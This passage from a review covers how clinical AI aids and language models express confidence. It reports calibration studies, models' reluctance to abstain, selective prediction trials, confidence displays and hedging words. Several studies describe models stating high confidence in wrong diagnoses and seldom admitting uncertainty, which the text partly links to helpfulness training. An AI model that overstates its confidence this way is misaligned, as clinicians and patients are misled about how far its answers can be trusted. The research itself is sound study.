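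The error differed between specialties, which the averages don't show. Across the six models, it was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so some of the variation is due to chance.

A model that stated 90% confidence in every answer and was always right would have a calibration error of 0.10, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to say that an error of this size means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. A low calibration error also does not show that clinicians can use the stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time, so it could have had almost no calibration error by stating 91% confidence in every answer.

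Unlike real patients' cases, exam questions normally contain all the necessary information and list the right answer among the options. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 MedMCQA questions, first adding warnings that clinical details might be missing. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, with GPT-4o's falling from 90.9% to 89.5% under the strongest warning. The researchers see this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the warnings removed no information from the questions and accuracy did not fall, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

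In their second, more informative test, they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so every other choice was wrong. The table leaves out Llama-3-8B because its published rates of abstention and wrong answers do not add up to 100%.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Stated confidence, original questions | Abstained, right option removed | Stated confidence, right option removed | Wrong with high confidence (80% or more), right option removed |
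|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o, but its confidence fell further when the right answer was missing. It chose a wrong option 81% of the time, usually with a stated confidence below 80%. A clinician would have had some warning only if the confidence was shown with the answers.

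Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, found the same reluctance to abstain in 17 models. On difficult real cases published in JAMA journals, GPT-5.2 abstained about 50% of the time when the replacement option was "None of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know", and 20% when it was "I need assistance". GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases when the researchers offered it alongside "None of the above". The average across all 17 models was 5%, while 71% of choices were wrong diagnoses or treatments.

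Guo and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes them avoid admitting uncertainty. Some failures to abstain may also come from the wording of the answer options. Both studies removed the correct option but left the case description intact. If the description clearly points to an answer that is not listed, "None of the above" is accurate, but "I don't know" and "insufficient information" are not. Choosing a wrong diagnosis is still an error however the abstention option is worded, and GPT-5.2 made this error half the time even when that option was accurate.

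Ren and colleagues came closer to a real consultation by withholding parts of the case. They gave models between 1% and 100% of each patient's information and asked for a diagnosis at each stage. A diagnosis can fit everything the patient has said so far and still rest on too little information. Someone with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever might have appendicitis, but an assistant should not be 98% confident of it before asking about diarrhoea.

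To deal with this, they built a method called MedConf. It looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed diagnosis, has the model mark which of them the patient's account supports, contradicts or leaves out, and combines the marks into a confidence score. On simulated patients, with the model Llama-3.1, its AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. That result comes from the developers' own benchmark. Even if the score were not useful, a clinician would still benefit from the list of symptoms missing from the patient's account.

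Extra training can help too. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, which tested models on hospital records, the best unmodified model scored 0.057 out of 1 for recognising when a diagnosis was uncertain, while models trained for the task scored between 0.594 and 0.658. Even after training, a model may be worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a non-medical study, a training method cut calibration error from 0.176 to 0.097 on the kinds of question used in training and from 0.305 to 0.182 on other kinds.

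A model can misstate even a good estimate when putting it into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of invented risk estimates, some presented as a patient's risk of cancer or of a severe drug reaction. Each model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. Most models were fairly consistent in choosing the same phrase when given the same numbers again. The larger problem was that stronger phrases did not always go with higher numbers.

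GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on this for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, where no model exceeded 0.40. A different scoring method raised GPT-5.4's certainty score to 0.57. The models tended to choose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whether or not the estimates agreed closely. A designer who already has a tested number can avoid this problem by displaying the number or by deciding in advance which phrase goes with each range.

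Developers replace models quickly, and these results vary widely from one model to the next. A designer needs figures for the exact model and prompt in use, for each specialty the aid will serve, and for patients whose records are incomplete.

### Withholding uncertain answers

If an aid's low-confidence answers are often wrong, a designer can use selective prediction, in which the aid withholds any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold and tells the clinician it has done so. Language models rarely abstain on their own, so the threshold usually has to be applied separately from the answer.

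Suppose an aid handles 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. The designer withholds the 200 answers with the lowest confidence, and half of those are wrong. The clinician sees the other 800 answers, of which 700 are right, so the accuracy of the displayed advice rises from 80% to 87.5%. But the clinician still sees 100 wrong answers, and the aid has hidden 100 right ones. Withholding 200 answers at random would have hidden only about 40 wrong ones.

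Whether patients benefit from withholding depends on how accurate the clinician is on the withheld cases. If she always defers to the aid, she gets 800 cases right when she sees every answer. With withholding, she gets 700 right by deferring and decides the 200 withheld cases herself. If she is right on 65% of those, her total rises to 830. At 50% it stays at 800, and at 40% it falls to 780. Cases that are difficult for the aid may well be difficult for her too, so her usual accuracy probably overstates how well she would do on them.

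Raising the threshold hides more wrong answers and more right ones. Boie and colleagues point out that no single threshold suits every use.

The calculation also assumes that a clinician who reads "no prediction" decides as she would without the aid. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) with 259 clinicians from nine American states. About three quarters were physicians, and the rest were physician assistants and nurse practitioners. The aid was a fixed display rather than a conversational assistant.

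Each clinician read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, drawn from a set of 45. For each patient, they rated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) were contributing. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. They then chose whether to give the standard treatment for each: antibiotics, diuretics or steroids.

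Clinicians judged the first three cases without the aid. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the aid's score for every condition, while the other 134 had some scores withheld. The screen showed "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld score. Before they began, the 134 clinicians had to confirm in a short quiz that this message meant the aid was giving no opinion either way.

The researchers used the known right answers, rather than a real confidence threshold, to choose which predictions to withhold. They picked 28 of the aid's 135 predictions, and only about 10% of those 28 were right. This let them study how clinicians respond to withholding without testing how well a threshold finds errors. It also makes the study close to a best case, since the threshold in the example above hid as many right answers as wrong ones.

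The results for those 28 predictions were:

| Outcome | No aid | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent condition diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present condition missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Absent condition treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present condition left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

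Withholding the wrong predictions restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them. The appendix shows a similar pattern, with accuracy at 63% without the aid, 53% with the wrong predictions shown and 62% with them withheld. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners lost 21 percentage points when they saw the wrong predictions and regained 15 when the aid withheld them. Physicians lost 6 and regained 4. The groups were too small for the researchers to test the difference.

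The improvement came from fewer false positives, meaning diagnoses or treatments for conditions the patient did not have. When the aid wrongly reported pneumonia, clinicians tended to diagnose it, and hiding the prediction removed that influence. Hiding a wrong all-clear did not reduce missed conditions, although it should have returned their rate to its level without the aid.

Jabbour and colleagues describe these changes as 18% more missed diagnoses and 35% more missed treatments than without the aid. The increases are 7 and 11 percentage points, and only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians always saw the cases without the aid first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of any difference between those cases and the later ones. The comparison between showing and withholding predictions avoids this problem because the researchers randomly assigned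 clinicians to those two groups.

Whether a designer should have the aid withhold advice depends partly on which error does more harm. Withholding looks useful where the main danger is unnecessary treatment, but much less useful where it is leaving a serious condition untreated, because clinicians did that about as often after a deferral as after wrong advice.

### Whether clinicians read silence as advice

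The diagnoses suggest that some clinicians took the deferral message as a sign that the condition was absent. After a deferral, clinicians made fewer false positive diagnoses but missed more conditions than they did without an aid, which is consistent with the message making them slightly less inclined to diagnose anything. The treatment decisions fit this explanation less well, because clinicians left more conditions untreated after a deferral but did not reduce unnecessary treatment.

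If they did read the message this way, they probably drew the opposite of the right conclusion. About half of the withheld predictions concerned a condition the patient had, compared with about a third of all 135 predictions, assuming that the more common label was "absent". A clinician who knew this should have suspected the condition more after seeing the message. The clinicians in the study had no way of knowing it, and they had been told in the quiz not to infer anything from the message.

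A withheld prediction can therefore be evidence about whether a patient has the condition, even if the aid's designer didn't intend it to be. Another aid might withhold predictions mostly for patients without the condition. A designer can check this by counting how many patients with a withheld prediction turn out to have the condition, and could include that figure in the notice. Jabbour and colleagues tested only one wording, so it is unknown whether including the figure would lead clinicians to miss fewer conditions.

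They offer two other explanations. Clinicians rated cases with deferrals as slightly harder, and this difficulty may have slowed their reasoning and led to more mistakes. But the ratings rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale, which seems too little to account for the extra missed treatments. The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily than the one without. If the screen shows high scores for heart failure and COPD and nothing for pneumonia, a clinician may settle on the first two.

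Hiding all three scores whenever one is unreliable would remove that contrast but also hide good advice. On the predictions that were mostly right, seeing the aid's scores raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 86%.

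## Showing confidence as a number, a colour or a label

Once a confidence estimate separates right answers from wrong ones, the designer has to decide how to show it. The same estimate can appear as a percentage, a ranked list of probabilities, a coloured light, a label or marks within the text. The format determines how much of the estimate the clinician sees and how much she has to work out for herself.

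### What each format shows and hides

A percentage, such as "Pulmonary embolism, 85%", keeps the most detail about a single answer. The clinician can combine it with her own view of the patient, as Bayes' rule requires, and choose her own threshold for checking. For example, she might check any answer below 95% when the treatment is dangerous, but only those below 70% when it is harmless. This works only if the aid is well calibrated, because she has to trust the number as shown.

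When an aid estimates a risk, the percentage is easy to mistake for the aid's confidence in that estimate. An aid that estimates a patient's risk of stroke at 20% may have strong evidence for that figure or almost none. A 95% confidence interval, a range that reflects how precisely the data fix an estimate, can show the difference. "20% (15% to 26%)" is a much firmer estimate than "20% (4% to 55%)". The University of California, San Francisco, has registered a randomised trial that adds such intervals to an aid's predictions, some of which are misleading. The trial, with a planned 100 participants, will examine whether the format has a different effect when the prediction is misleading.

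A ranked list gives a probability for each diagnosis. Suppose the aid puts pulmonary embolism at 55% for the man with chest pain. If pneumonia has 40%, the clinician can look for a test that separates the two. If the other four diagnoses have about 11% each, she needs to consider a wider range of explanations. A display that showed only "Pulmonary embolism, 55%" would look the same in both situations. The list is especially useful when the second diagnosis is the more dangerous one, but it takes longer to read, and every number on it has to be calibrated.

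Showing probabilities, ranked or not, does not guarantee that people will defer to an aid more often when it is right. The Swedish participants in Hedman and colleagues' eardrum experiment saw probability scores and still followed right and wrong advice about equally often. Nobody in that experiment saw the aid's diagnosis without scores, so it is unclear whether the scores made any difference.

A traffic light is quick to read. Because it only sorts answers into groups, it can be useful even when the underlying percentages are wrong, as long as they tend to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. But sorting discards information. If the light turns from amber to green at 80%, answers at 79% and 81% look different, while answers at 79% and 45% may look the same.

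A green light can also encourage clinicians to stop checking. In the earlier example of 100 patients, six wrong answers would have a green light beside them, and a clinician who checked only the answers without a green light would miss all six. A label such as "high confidence" has the same drawback, but a colour-blind clinician can read it, so it makes sense to print the label next to the light.

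Confidence marks within the text suit long answers. A conversational assistant might name the right diagnosis and cite the right scan but get the dose of a drug wrong. A mark on the dose would direct the clinician to it, which one score for the whole answer would not do. This requires a separate confidence estimate for each claim, and a page covered in marks may be harder to use than a page with none.

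### A randomised trial of accuracy figures and traffic lights

Ihsan Qazi and his colleagues found that errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations lowered physicians' diagnostic scores, and later tested a display intended to prevent this. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they randomly assigned 72 physicians to one of two displays. All the physicians evaluated the same six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult or ignore. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

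According to the trial's registration, the participants were doctors registered in Pakistan who had completed at least ten hours of training in using a language model and evaluating its output. They worked in a supervised session of about 75 minutes. They could not question the model, because the researchers had generated all the recommendations in advance so that everyone would see the same text. The trial therefore tested a fixed display of advice written by a language model.

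The control group saw the recommendations alone. When physicians in the other group opened a recommendation, they also saw two cues:

- At the top of the panel was ChatGPT's diagnostic accuracy on standard medical test sets. This figure was the same for every case and was there to remind physicians that the model makes mistakes.
- Below it was a rating of the specific recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the display used the average.

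The colour depended on how that average compared with the accuracy figure at the top:

| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy |
| Orange | At or above the benchmark accuracy, but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

A low rating from one model can trigger a warning even if the other two models' ratings are close to 100%. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 85%. If two models rate a recommendation at 95% and the third rates it at 60%, the average is 83% and the light is red. If the third rating is 70%, the average is 87% and the light is orange.

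Green requires all three models to be completely confident, so it should be rare. Even if all three were 99% confident, the light would be orange. The researchers intended orange to keep physicians from becoming complacent, and the panel still showed its standard warnings when the light was green. These choices avoid much of the danger of false reassurance. But orange covers everything from a borderline answer to a nearly certain one, so a physician who sees it all day may stop noticing it.

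Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which display each physician had used. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, *P* = 0.016). This is randomised evidence that a confidence display can help physicians work better with a language model's advice. However, the interval is wide, and an improvement of 1.4 points would matter little.

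According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, physicians were scored on naming three possible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing up to three next steps. The best choice of leading diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable one 9, while most other items earned 1 point each. If a case carried 30 to 40 points in total, the difference of 7.6 percentage points would be equivalent to one more correct leading diagnosis in every six to eight cases.

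#### Whether the gain came from rejecting bad advice

The registered aim was to improve scores on the cases with flawed recommendations, but the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. Several quite different effects would produce the same average:

| Change on three cases with right advice | Change on three cases with wrong advice | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 |
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
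| −5.0 | +20.2 | +7.6 |

In the first row, the cues protected physicians from errors without any drawback. In the second, they made physicians more careful or more engaged with every case. In the third, they also led physicians to reject some good advice. The third display would be worthwhile if the aid were wrong half the time, as it was in the trial. If the aid were wrong in one case out of ten, the same display would lower the average score by about 2.5 points, because the loss on the nine cases where the aid was right would outweigh the gain on the one where it was wrong.

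A designer therefore needs separate results for right and wrong advice, but the trial's abstract gives only the combined figure. The researchers also did not record each physician's diagnosis before showing the advice, so nobody can calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR) from the trial.

#### Which part of the display helped

The intervention combined a general accuracy figure, a rating for each case and a colour. Everyone in the treatment group received all three, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered. Physicians could not have used the accuracy figure alone to identify the wrong recommendations, because it was the same for every case, but it might have led them to check all the recommendations more closely. The figure may also have been misleading, because half the trial's recommendations were wrong by design and a benchmark accuracy well above 50%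 would have overstated their reliability.

To separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the light, researchers would need to show one group only the figure and another only the light. A further group could see lights with randomly assigned colours. If random lights helped as much as real ones, the benefit would have come from the reminder to be careful rather than the confidence estimate.

The researchers inserted errors into the recommendations before the three models rated them, which may also have made the light look better than it would in practice. A model may easily detect an error that someone else inserted but miss one it would have made itself. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, belongs to the same generation as ChatGPT-5.1, which produced the recommendations. In ordinary use, the errors would be ChatGPT-5.1's own, and GPT-5.1 would be more likely to approve them.

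Even with these reservations, the trial is the closest match to what many designers want to build, because it tested practising physicians with a recent language model and a display that adapts to the case. It supports trying a case-specific warning, but a hospital would still have to test the warning on errors its own assistant makes.

### How clinicians respond to high and low confidence

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) compared the effects of high and low displayed confidence scores in a web experiment on breast cancer diagnosis with 28 healthcare professionals. High scores substantially increased participants' trust in the aid but led them to over-rely on it, which lowered their diagnostic accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and agreement with the aid, and participants took longer over their diagnoses.

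People slowed down and agreed less often when scores were low, as a designer would hope. Clinicians should follow high scores more readily if the scores are well calibrated, and doing so is a problem only when the answers are wrong. The experiment therefore strengthens the case for testing the highest scores most thoroughly, because clinicians are least likely to catch the errors that come with them.

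The experiment had only 28 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain. It also used an interrupted time series, in which the same people use successive versions of a display. Their behaviour may therefore have changed partly because they were more practised or more tired by the later versions.

A larger study found that clinicians responded much less to displayed certainty. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in magnified skin images. In the second phase, clinicians saw the classifier's diagnosis. In the third, they also saw an explanation and an indication of how certain the classifier was.

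The researchers compared images on which the classifier was confident with those on which it was uncertain:

| Clinicians' average rating | Classifier confident | Classifier uncertain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own diagnosis, certainty hidden | 7.54 | 7.47 | 0.07 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis, certainty shown | 7.82 | 7.69 | 0.13 |
| Trust in the classifier's diagnosis, certainty hidden | 6.74 | 6.67 | 0.07 |
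| Trust in the classifier's diagnosis, certainty shown | 6.95 | 6.96 | −0.01 |

When clinicians could see the classifier's certainty, they were slightly more confident on images where the classifier was confident than on images where it was not (7.82 compared with 7.69). Chanda and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant. But about half of it was also present when the certainty was hidden, presumably because some images were easier for both the clinicians and the classifier, so the display can account for only about 0.06 points.

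Even that small effect is doubtful, because the significance test treated the 1,714 ratings as independent although each clinician contributed about 15 of them. The difference was significant in only one of the two phases, but that does not show that the phases differed from each other.

Displayed certainty made no difference to trust. Average trust was 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the classifier's diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed. These clinicians seem to have judged each diagnosis mainly by comparing it with their own, and paid little attention to the classifier's certainty. They may also have overlooked the certainty because it appeared together with a written explanation and outlined regions of the image.

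The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Rezaeian and colleagues examined trust, agreement and accuracy, whereas the dermatology comparison covers only clinicians' confidence and their trust in the classifier. A clinician can change her diagnosis after seeing a low score and feel just as sure of the new one. To judge a display, researchers need to record what clinicians decide at each level of displayed confidence and whether those decisions are correct.

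An AI system's confidence also has a modest effect on how people feel about their decisions in research without clinicians. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.88 out of 7 when an AI system's certainty was high and 5.63 when it was low. Their ratings differed less between decisions with correct and incorrect advice, by about 0.14 points.

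### Marking uncertainty within an answer

Most research on confidence displays uses classifiers, but Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested several ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's longer answers. They analysed responses from 192 US university graduates who had used language models but did not work in medicine. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four and wrong on four.

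The researchers generated the answers in advance and kept their content the same for everyone. They randomly assigned participants to one of four displays:

- **No uncertainty.** Participants saw the answer alone.
- **Whole answer.** A red bar showed how uncertain the model was about its answer, based on a rating the model gave when prompted.
- **Reasoning step.** A diagram showed the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score, which also came from prompting the model.
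- **Word.** A red background marked uncertain words, with a darker shade for greater uncertainty. The shading came from the probabilities the model computed as it generated the text. Participants could point at a word to see its score, or hide the shading below a threshold they chose.

Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding. The table shows how often they agreed with the model and how accurate they were:

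| Display | Agreed when model was right | Agreed when model was wrong | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Marking individual words increased participants' overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about 6 points whether the model was right or wrong, so participants did not get better at choosing when to defer.

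Marking words as uncertain made people agree more. This may be because most of the text had little or no shading and so looked reliable, or because the shading made the answer seem thorough. A word's probability partly reflects how many other ways there are to phrase the same point, so the darkest shading may not fall on the claims most likely to be false. Some participants found the marks a useful guide to what needed checking, but opinions were more divided on this display than on the other two.

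A single bar for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the model. In the table, people shown the bar agreed less often when the model was right and slightly more often when it was wrong, but differences of this size could be due to chance.

The clearest effect of marking uncertainty in the reasoning steps was that participants checked less. They opened a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% among those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that this display discourages independent fact-checking.

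A more favourable interpretation of the drop in searches is that the step diagram may have helped people save their searches for the answers that needed them. In the study, participants who saw the diagram searched on 34% of questions when the model was wrong and only 16% when it was right. People who saw no uncertainty did not search significantly more often when the model was wrong. But the diagram didn't help participants reach better decisions, since they agreed with wrong answers as often as people who saw no uncertainty. They also didn't finish significantly faster.

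The experiment cannot isolate the effect of marking smaller or larger parts of an answer, because each display used a different picture and the word display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty. The step diagram also laid out arguments for and against the answer, which might have reduced checking even without scores. The researchers argue that these differences are realistic because estimates at each level call for different methods and suit different displays.

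The researchers also chose not to select answers based on the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and language models often remain confident when they are wrong. Marks that don't single out the errors can't help people find them, whatever their format. The results are a reason for caution about using a standard method to mark uncertainty in medical answers, but better estimates might give better results. Clinicians might also respond differently, because they can sometimes recognise a suspicious claim without looking it up.

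#### When colours mean something other than confidence

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that uses colour to underline sentences in a child's medical record that match diagnostic criteria for autism. Each colour stands for a different criterion, not a level of confidence. The software also suggests a diagnosis by counting the matches.

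The software computes a probability for each match but doesn't display it. Instead, the clinician can move a slider between lenient and strict matching, which changes the underlined sentences and the suggested diagnosis. If a small movement reverses the diagnosis, the clinician can see that the suggestion rests on weak matches without having to interpret a percentage. However, a clinician in a hurry may not use the slider and so would miss this.

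Twenty-one clinicians each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without. Their accuracy was 57% with it and 67% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians still in training were right 69% of the time when the software was right and never when it was wrong. Those who had completed training were right 56% of the time when the software was right and 67% of the time when it was wrong.

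The published percentages imply that the 0% figure represents only four decisions. Clinicians' confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong. The study did not compare displays, so we cannot tell from it whether visible probabilities would have helped. It does show that highlighting evidence is different from warning about uncertainty. Five underlined sentences may look like strong support for a diagnosis even if the software's confidence in each was low. A designer who uses colour both to highlight evidence and to warn about uncertainty should make the two sets of marks look clearly different.

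### Why fewer overrides do not prove better decisions

Hospitals often want to know an aid's override rate, the share of its recommendations that clinicians reject. A confidence display that lowers this rate can look like a success, as it does in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, by Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025). They report that a new framework combining confidence with other measures cut the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. The rate was 1.7% for answers with 90–99% confidence and 99.3% for those with 70–79% confidence.

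In this study, the researchers took 6,689 records of patients with cardiovascular disease from a database of admissions to a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and had a language model, Qwen 2.5, generate a diagnosis for each. A formula then scored each diagnosis, and the researchers counted those below a threshold as overridden, although no clinician had overridden them.

The score is a weighted sum:

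score = *w*₁ × confidence + *w*₂ × similarity + *w*₃ × length

Confidence is the model's own rating of its diagnosis. Similarity measures how close the diagnosis is in meaning to the one in the patient's record. Length gives full credit to diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters and less to others. The weights and the threshold depend on how clear the model rates its own explanation. For the explanations it rates clearest, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.55.

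Suppose the model has a confidence score of 0.95 and its output describes the explanation of its diagnosis as clear. The diagnosis is of a suitable length, but its similarity to the one in the record is only 0.1. Its score is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.705. This is above the threshold of 0.55, so the formula accepts a diagnosis that has almost nothing in common with the documented one.

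Confidence is part of the score, and a low score counts as an override, so high-confidence diagnoses were bound to have fewer overrides. The fall from 87.64% to 33.29% followed repeated adjustments to the thresholds and other parameters. The same diagnosis with a score of 0.60 counts as overridden if the threshold is 0.65 and accepted if it is 0.55.

The formula also could not work in this form at the bedside, because it needs the correct diagnosis from the patient's record to calculate similarity, and the clinician is still trying to work out that diagnosis.

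Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as clinicians' behaviour, for example by attributing the 99.3% rate to clinicians' rejection of uncertain predictions. They acknowledge as a limitation that they still need to compare the framework's override rates with those of real physicians. The article also gives the number of overrides at 90–99% confidence as 390 out of 2,298, but the overall total implies 40, which matches the published 1.7%.

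Even a real fall in overrides would not show that clinicians were making better decisions. Suppose that an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 850 are right and 150 are wrong. Clinicians use it first with an old display and then with a new one that makes the aid look more confident:

| Outcome | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 200 (20%) | 80 (8%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 120 |
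| Right recommendations overridden | 90 | 50 |
| Total mistakes | 130 | 170 |

With the new display, clinicians override less than half as many recommendations and reject fewer good ones. But they also accept three times as many bad ones and make more mistakes overall. The display would look like an improvement if it were judged only by the override rate.

A lower rate could equally be a sign of progress. If clinicians had overridden the same 80 recommendations but 70 of them had been wrong, they would have made only 90 mistakes. To tell which has happened, a hospital has to check whether the recommendations were right, both the ones clinicians overrode and a sample of the ones they accepted. The accepted ones are easy to neglect because nobody complained about them, but over-reliance does harm when clinicians accept recommendations that are wrong.

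## Hedging and tone within an answer

Designers can change a confidence percentage or traffic-light indicator without changing the aid's answer, but in a conversational assistant, the wording of the answer also conveys confidence. "This is a pulmonary embolism" and "this may be a pulmonary embolism" name the same diagnosis, but "may" gives the clinician a reason to test before treating.

### Where a hedge attaches and who voices it

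A hedge can apply to a whole answer, to one claim in it, or to the next step. For the man of 58 with breathlessness and chest pain, an assistant might generate any of these:

| What the hedge applies to | Wording |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | "I'm not sure, but this is a pulmonary embolism from a clot in his calf, and he needs a scan." |
| One claim | "This is a pulmonary embolism, and he needs a scan. The clot may have come from his calf." |
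| Next step | "This is a pulmonary embolism from a clot in his calf. You might consider a scan." |

When a hedge covers the whole answer, the clinician cannot tell whether the diagnosis, the origin of the clot or the need for a scan is in doubt. If it covers only the claim that the clot came from the calf, she knows that the doubt concerns a detail. "You might consider a scan" could mean that the scan may not help, or it could be a polite way to recommend one.

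The wording also suggests where the doubt comes from. "I'm not sure" suggests that the assistant lacks knowledge, whereas "it is unclear" suggests that the evidence is thin or conflicting. A specialist could fill a gap in the assistant's knowledge, but could not answer a question that medicine has yet to settle.

### The percentage that readers hear in "likely"

Readers attach very different numbers to the same hedge. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another a chance of at least 75%. Each person's interpretation tends to be fairly consistent over time, although some studies dispute this. The number also depends on context, including how common the reader believes the event to be, so "likely" may suggest one percentage for a common disease and another for a rare one.

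Suppose an assistant uses "likely" for a 60% chance of pulmonary embolism, and the clinician starts blood thinners before the scan only if the chance is above 70%. If she takes "likely" to mean at least 75%, she will start them, though she would have waited for the scan if she had seen the number.

Physicians also disagree about these words, as Bryant and Norman reported in *Expressions of Probability* (1980). Kong, Barnett and colleagues surveyed medical professionals on the question in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986). Physicians still use such words heavily. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, cites a survey in which only about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. In another survey, family physicians described heart risk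 with numbers or graphs in 27% of visits and used only words in the rest.

A published scale that assigns a probability range to each word is of limited help. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviewed the research and found that the meanings people gave to different terms overlapped heavily, and that some readers even reversed the terms' intended order. Readers also underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. Giving them the scale only slightly reduced the mismatch between the intended meanings and their interpretations.

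Numbers work better where the reader cannot miss them. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared four formats with 924 people online, using the US intelligence agencies' probability scale. Readers came substantially closer to the intended meaning only when the range appeared in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". An assistant could likewise write "likely (60–70%)", provided the range comes from a tested confidence estimate. Precision alone does not make a number more trustworthy, since people's intuitive percentages tend to be overconfident, as *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes.

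Some models choose probability words well when they already have the numbers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared models' word choices with the ranges that experts attach to each word. GPT-5.4 was off by an average of 8 percentage points, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate how likely the event was. Even if an assistant picks the word an expert would pick, the clinician may take it to mean a different percentage.

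### An experiment with "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether hedges change what people do. The researchers recruited 404 laypeople in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and chose medical questions that most laypeople could not answer from memory.

Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions. All four groups could search the web, and three of them also saw answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. These answers were lightly edited responses from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong.

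One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". One group read first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other read impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the text was identical. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

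| Result | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the system's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the system's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
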